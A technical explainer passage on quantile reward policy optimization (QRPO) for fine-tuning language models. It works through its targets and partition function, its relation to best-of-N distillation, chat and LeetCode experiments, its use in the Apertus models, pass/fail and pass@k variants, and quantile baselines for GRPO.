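When β is 0.1 or less, exp(1/β) is so large that the −1 hardly matters, and β log Z is very close to 1 + β log β. The whole algorithm is:

1. Sample n answers to each prompt from the reference policy and score them.
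2. Score each training answer and record its probability under the reference policy.
3. Set the training answer's quantile to the share of the n reference scores that are no higher than its own.
4. Minimise the loss by gradient descent, starting from the reference policy.

The first three steps happen once, before training. The answers from step 1 can also serve as training data.

### The targets at β = 0.1

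The loss for an answer is zero when its probability has changed by a factor of exp(q/β)/Z. At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203. Suppose the reference policy writes four answers to a prompt, with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and the training data contains five others:

| Score of the training answer | Quantile | Target probability, relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 10 times |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 times |
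| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.07 times |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.006 times |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.0005 times |

The break-even point is β log Z, about 0.77. An answer has to rank in the top 23% to become more likely, so one that beats three of the four references becomes slightly less likely. The break-even point rises to 0.95 at β = 0.01 and to 0.99 at β = 0.001.

With a small β, QRPO therefore lowers the probability of most training answers, as DPO often does. In one preference dataset, the preferred answers had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. At β = 0.1, the preferred answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, but at 0.01 and below, both became less likely. QRPO's targets are finite, unlike DPO's, but the loss doesn't control which answers gain the probability that the training answers lose. Matrenok and colleagues found that training with a small β improved the model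 quickly at first, then degraded it sharply. They attribute this to probability moving to answers outside the data.

No target can exceed about 1/β, similar to the limit under the chi-squared penalty. Even if a reward model greatly overrates a rare answer, QRPO's target at β = 0.1 is to make that answer at most ten times as likely. Because the quantile always runs from 0 to 1, β is also comparable across tasks.

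These advantages come from discarding information. In the table, an answer that scored 0.91 would have the same target as one that scored 0.99. The quantile also doesn't show whether the reference answers were good, so the best of several terrible answers still ranks at the top. But when a stronger model wrote both answers in a preference pair, QRPO can raise the probability of both, while DPO lowers one relative to the other.

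The figure of 10⁴⁰ makes the gain in precision look larger than it is, because the same β lets the optimal policy move much further from the reference policy with raw rewards than with quantile rewards. With normally distributed raw rewards and β at a tenth of their standard deviation, the optimal policy's average answer is ten standard deviations better than the reference policy's, and its KL divergence from the reference is 50. With quantile rewards and β = 0.1, the optimal policy's divergence is only 1.3. Raising β for the raw reward until its optimal policy is equally close reduces the number of answers required by the same formula from 10⁴⁰ to about 14. The gain is still real at the smaller values of β that worked best for chat. With quantile rewards and β = 0.0003, the divergence is 7.1, and the raw reward would require about 1.5 million answers per prompt at the same divergence.

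### The link to best-of-N selection

*Best-of-N* selection improves answers without training the model. The model writes N answers, and a reward model picks the best. An answer at quantile q is picked only if the other N − 1 all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by N · q^(N−1).

Two earlier methods, BOND by Pier Giuseppe Sessa and colleagues and vBoN by Afra Amini and colleagues, train a model to produce this distribution directly, which saves writing N answers every time someone uses the model. Both build on the fact that best-of-N is the optimal policy when the reward is the logarithm of the quantile. The formula for the optimum shows why. With log q as the reward, exp(r/β) becomes q^(1/β), and dividing by its average over an even spread gives

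(1 + 1/β) · q^(1/β),

which is exactly best-of-N with N = 1/β + 1. At β = 0.1, N is 11.

QRPO uses q instead of log q, but the two have similar effects on the best answers, which matter most. A top-ranked answer becomes 10 times as likely under QRPO and 11 times as likely under best-of-11. An answer at quantile 0.75 ends at 0.82 of its old probability under QRPO and 0.62 under best-of-11. The relative difference is larger for poor answers, and at the median the figures are 0.07 and 0.01. Matrenok and colleagues prove that, as β shrinks, smooth increasing functions of the quantile lead to the same policy, provided that they are finite and still rising at the top quantile and that β is adjusted for their slope there.

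A developer can apply any such function f to the quantile before training, and Z is then the average of exp(f(t)/β) over t spread evenly between 0 and 1. One choice of f could restore a bell-shaped reward, but it is infinite at a quantile of 1, which is the estimate for any answer that beats every reference. Similarly, log q is infinite at 0. The plain quantile is finite at both ends. In preliminary experiments, log q did slightly worse. Matrenok and colleagues leave to future work a full comparison with BOND and vBoN, which match whole distributions instead of fitting a squared loss.

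If the reward stays fixed, two rounds at β = 0.1 have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.05, which makes the best answers about 20 times as likely. But if the developer also recomputes the quantiles against the new reference policy, each round multiplies the best answers' probability by 10, for a total of 100. This is like choosing the best of 11 answers that were each already the best of 11. Recomputing is useful because an improved model beats nearly all the old reference answers, so the old quantiles no longer distinguish its good answers from its excellent ones. It also makes each extra round move the model much further than it would with a fixed reward.

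### Chat and coding experiments

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, which uses the average log-probability per token and no reference policy. They trained 225 models with each method. Of these, 216 were chat models, covering every combination of two starting models (Llama 8B and Mistral 7B), two datasets, six data settings and nine choices of learning rate and β. They trained the other nine to write code.

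The six data settings combined two starting models with three sources of training answers. The starting model was either the original or a version fine-tuned on the preferred answers. The training answers were the dataset's own, the best and worst of six generated by the starting model, or two of those six chosen at random. One of the datasets, Magpie-Air, contains answers from a stronger model, while those in UltraFeedback come from many models and vary in quality. The researchers picked each method's best checkpoint on one half of the test prompts and reported its reward on the other half, a precaution not taken in several of the studies of stale data.

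AlpacaEval 2 then measured how often a judge preferred the resulting model's answers to those of an early GPT-4 model, with an adjustment for length:

| Starting model and dataset | Before training | DPO | REBEL | SimPO | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 18.1% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 49.2% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 18.1% | 39.4% | 39.5% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 27.6% | 42.1% | 40.7% | 44.0% | 44.4% |
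| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 27.2% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% | 38.8% |

QRPO led by 1.4 and 2.8 points on Llama, but on Mistral it scored about the same as SimPO. Without the length adjustment, DPO beat QRPO on Mistral with both datasets. The error bars cover only the evaluation, because training every model several times would have been too expensive.

The coding task suits QRPO better in principle, because its reward was a numerical score, the share of tests a LeetCode solution passed. The starting model passed 20.9% of tests on average. QRPO raised this to 32.7%, DPO to 30.2%, REBEL to 26.1% and SimPO to 22.3%, while fine-tuning on correct solutions lowered it to 18.8%. But each half of the test set had only about 110 problems, and on the half used to choose checkpoints, DPO scored 31.7% and QRPO 31.6%. QRPO is clearly competitive with DPO on this task, but there is only weak evidence that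 it is better.

The researchers also looked for *length bias*, where training favours longer answers whether or not they are better. They compared the length of each model's answers with the reward implied by its log-ratios. On Llama with Magpie-Air, longer answers had higher implied rewards under DPO and SimPO, but not under QRPO or REBEL. The reward model's developers had trained it to resist length bias, and QRPO and REBEL, which used its scores directly, seem to have kept this property. QRPO's answers could still be long, and its Llama model trained on UltraFeedback won 65.6% of comparisons before the length adjustment and 49.8% after it.

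### How many reference answers, and whose data

If an answer's true quantile is q, estimating it from n reference answers gives a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n). For an answer at the median, this is 0.5 with one reference and 0.16 with ten. For an answer at quantile 0.99, it is 0.1 with only one reference.

This explains the results when Matrenok and colleagues varied n for the Llama model on Magpie-Air. Many training answers from the model's own starting checkpoint ranked near the middle, and performance rose steadily with more references. Most answers from the stronger model beat nearly everything the reference policy wrote, so one to three references were enough. In the main experiments, the researchers used one reference for Magpie-Air, three for UltraFeedback and 20 for LeetCode.

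The better source of data depended on β. At β = 0.1, the model's own answers gave better results than the stronger model's, even with fairly few references. At β = 0.003, the stronger model's answers gave the best results overall, and the model's own answers came close only with many references. Noise in the quantile is part of the reason, because an error of 0.1 changes the target by a factor of e at β = 0.1 but e³³ at β = 0.003.

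Most of the best models came from the second regime, which combines a small β with a stronger model's answers. Matrenok and colleagues still advise against it for large training pipelines, where damage to other skills matters and a narrow benchmark wouldn't reveal it. They instead recommend a larger β, the model's own answers, and several rounds of updating the reference policy and sampling again.

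Using the same answers as both references and training data introduces a bias, because each answer is counted among those that score no higher than itself. With ten answers, the quantiles are 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. At β = 0.1, QRPO's target ratios for these quantiles average 1.58, although they should average 1 because a policy's probabilities sum to 1. The excess shrinks as the number of answers grows, and with 20 answers the average is 1.27. OAPL's estimate doesn't have this problem, because it computes Z from the same group of answers.

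All these experiments used fixed datasets. The runs on a model's own answers resemble training on stale data, since the lag grew from zero to several hundred updates, but the researchers didn't vary the lag separately. They didn't test QRPO with fresh sampling, or compare it with GRPO or another policy-gradient method on the same stale data. They also left out DRO, the closest earlier method, partly because it had no public implementation. Each prompt and its answer together had at most 2,048 tokens, so the results provide little evidence about long reasoning.

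### Use in the Apertus models

Two months after the QRPO paper, a much larger Swiss project used the method to align its open multilingual models, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning (*Apertus*, 2025). Each prompt had ten reference answers, and the training data mixed these with answers from other models. QRPO and DPO did about equally well on the 8-billion-parameter model, and QRPO did better on the larger one.

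QRPO needs only a ranking, and the quantile puts different sources of judgement on the same scale, so they were easy to combine. A reward model scored answers on ordinary topics. On controversial ones, a language model scored each answer from 1 to 9 against a charter of Swiss constitutional values, then compared the top five in pairs to refine their order.

The developers also divided β by the length of the answer, which improved both QRPO and DPO. They set β to 5, so the effective β was 0.05 for a 100-token answer and 0.01 for a 500-token answer. The shorter answer had to rank in the top 15% to become more likely, and its probability could rise to at most 20 times its reference value. The longer answer had to rank in the top 5%, but its probability could rise to as much as 100 times its reference value. *Apertus* also uses the length-adjusted β in the formula for Z. The target probabilities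 then still add up to one if quality is unrelated to length, but not if, for example, longer answers tend to be better. The effective β averaged about 0.03, which puts the threshold for becoming more likely at 0.895, so an answer had to match or beat at least nine of the ten references.

The next version uses online DPO instead of QRPO, with offline DPO first for the 70-billion-parameter model (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026). The change may have more to do with fresh data than with the loss. Starting from the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, offline DPO left the score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, at about 80%, while online DPO raised it to 86.1%. QRPO's loss also works on fresh answers, but online DPO can rank the answers in a new batch against each other, without scoring a separate set of reference answers.

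### Pass/fail rewards

The formula for Z assumes continuous rewards. With only right and wrong answers, there are so many ties that the quantiles are no longer evenly spread. If a share p of the reference policy's answers are correct, every correct answer has a quantile of 1 and every wrong one has a quantile of 1 − p. Matrenok and colleagues give a discrete version for rewards with fewer than about ten possible values. It estimates the share of answers at each value by counting and adds up the terms of Z directly:

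Z = p · exp(1/β) + (1 − p) · exp((1 − p)/β).

Suppose a quarter of the reference answers are correct and β is 0.1. Then Z is about 6,863, and the targets are 3.2 times the old probability for a correct answer and 0.26 times for a wrong one. The share of correct answers rises from 25% to 80%. The continuous formula would give multiples of 10 and 0.82, and the target probabilities would add up to 312% instead of 100%.

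The researchers didn't test the discrete version, which has the drawback of raising the odds of a correct answer most on problems the model already solves often. The gap between the quantiles of a right and a wrong answer is p, the model's success rate on the problem, so the odds rise by a factor of exp(p/β). With β = 0.1, this factor is over 8,000 on a problem that the model solves 90% of the time. On one that it solves 5% of the time, the factor is only 1.65, which raises the success rate to 8%. With a raw reward of 1 or 0, the factor is exp(1/β) for every problem. Pass/fail rewards also don't have the long tail that makes Z hard to estimate, so for maths problems a developer may be better off with the raw reward and an estimate like OAPL's.

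### Rewarding the best of several attempts

*Sharpening* is the tendency of reinforcement learning to concentrate a model on solutions it already finds easily, which can reduce the number of problems it solves when given many attempts. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) studies objectives that reward the best of k attempts rather than a single attempt. For right-or-wrong answers, *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of the k attempts succeeds, and for graded rewards, *max@k* is the expected score of the best one.

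They prove that an ordinary objective with one attempt can have the same optimal policy. For pass@k, the developer replaces β with a value that depends on the prompt,

β / (k(1 − p*)^(k−1)),

where p* is the success rate of the optimal policy, which the developer can calculate from the reference policy's success rate. The more reliably the model solves a problem, the stronger the penalty for changing its answers. This is the reverse of what the quantile does with pass/fail rewards, as the optimal success rates at β = 0.1 show:

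| Reference policy's success rate | Raw reward | Quantile reward | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.9% | 8% | 57% |
| 25% | nearly 100% | 80% | 65% |
| 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 90.3% |

For max@k, the developer transforms the reward instead:

S(r) = k ∫ F(u)^(k−1) du, from the lowest reward up to r,

where F(u) is the share of the optimal policy's answers that score no higher than u. Improving an answer's score matters only if it beats the other k − 1 attempts, and F(u)^(k−1) is the probability that all of them score no higher than u. Unfortunately, F depends on the policy that the developer is trying to find.

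Quantiles remove this difficulty too. If the reward is the quantile under the reference policy, the target for an answer is

π*(y)/π_ref(y) = C + Gᵏ/β,

where G is the share of the optimal policy's answers that rank no higher than y. A computer can work out C, and the relation between G and the quantile, before training, because they depend only on k and β. With k = 1, this is the ordinary QRPO target. With k = 4 and β = 0.1, C is about 0.51. A top-ranked answer still becomes about 10.5 times as likely, but an answer at the median keeps 56% of its old probability instead of 7%, and even the worst keeps about half.

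Best-of-N distillation and max@k training both use quantiles, but their aims are nearly opposite. Distillation concentrates the model's answers so that one attempt is as good as the best of N attempts was before, while max@k training keeps the answers varied so that the best of k future attempts is better.

In the sharpening study, Matrenok and colleagues tested the quantile version by training a 4-billion-parameter model on LeetCode problems with A*PO and GRPO. On harder programming problems, training with k = 1 typically gave the largest gain for a single attempt, but the starting model caught up as the number of attempts grew. Training with k = 2 or 4 gave a slightly smaller gain for a single attempt but did better with many. In separate maths experiments with right-or-wrong rewards, the adapted A*PO used only one fresh answer per prompt and matched a dedicated pass@k algorithm that needed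 at least k. Using fewer fresh answers helps most when sampling is slow.

The study samples the reference answers once and reuses them across runs, as QRPO does. The study's exact formula for max@k also assumes continuous rewards, so it is only approximate when the reward is the share of tests passed, where ties are common. The study didn't apply these transformations to QRPO or to deliberately stale data.

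### A quantile as GRPO's baseline

Despite its similar name, *quantile advantage estimation* (QAE; Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the raw rewards and replaces the group mean that GRPO subtracts with a quantile of the group's rewards. It addresses a different problem, which is keeping entropy steady during training. In a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and a raised upper clipping limit, entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80, and accuracy later stopped improving. Most of the entropy increase came from responses with negative advantages, and adjusting the clipping limit didn't prevent the plateau in accuracy.

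With right-or-wrong rewards, the new baseline is always 0 or 1. If K is the chosen quantile, the baseline is 0 when the group's success rate is at most 1 − K, and 1 otherwise. For K = 0.4 and eight responses, the advantages are:

| Correct responses | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong | QAE, correct | QAE, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 2.31 | 0 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0 | −2.31 |

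The model learns only from its rare successes on hard problems and only from its remaining failures on easy ones. With a well-chosen K, about 80% of responses had an advantage of zero. Wu and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy, that a baseline of 0 on hard problems minimizes the signed change in entropy per step, and that a baseline of 1 on easy problems maximizes it. In their experiments, the quantile baseline improved accuracy on the first attempt at competition maths problems and kept accuracy over 16 attempts about the same.

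QAE uses no reference policy or partition function, and Wu and colleagues designed it for live sampling. On a fixed dataset, its rule for easy problems could be harmful because it would train the model only on old failures.
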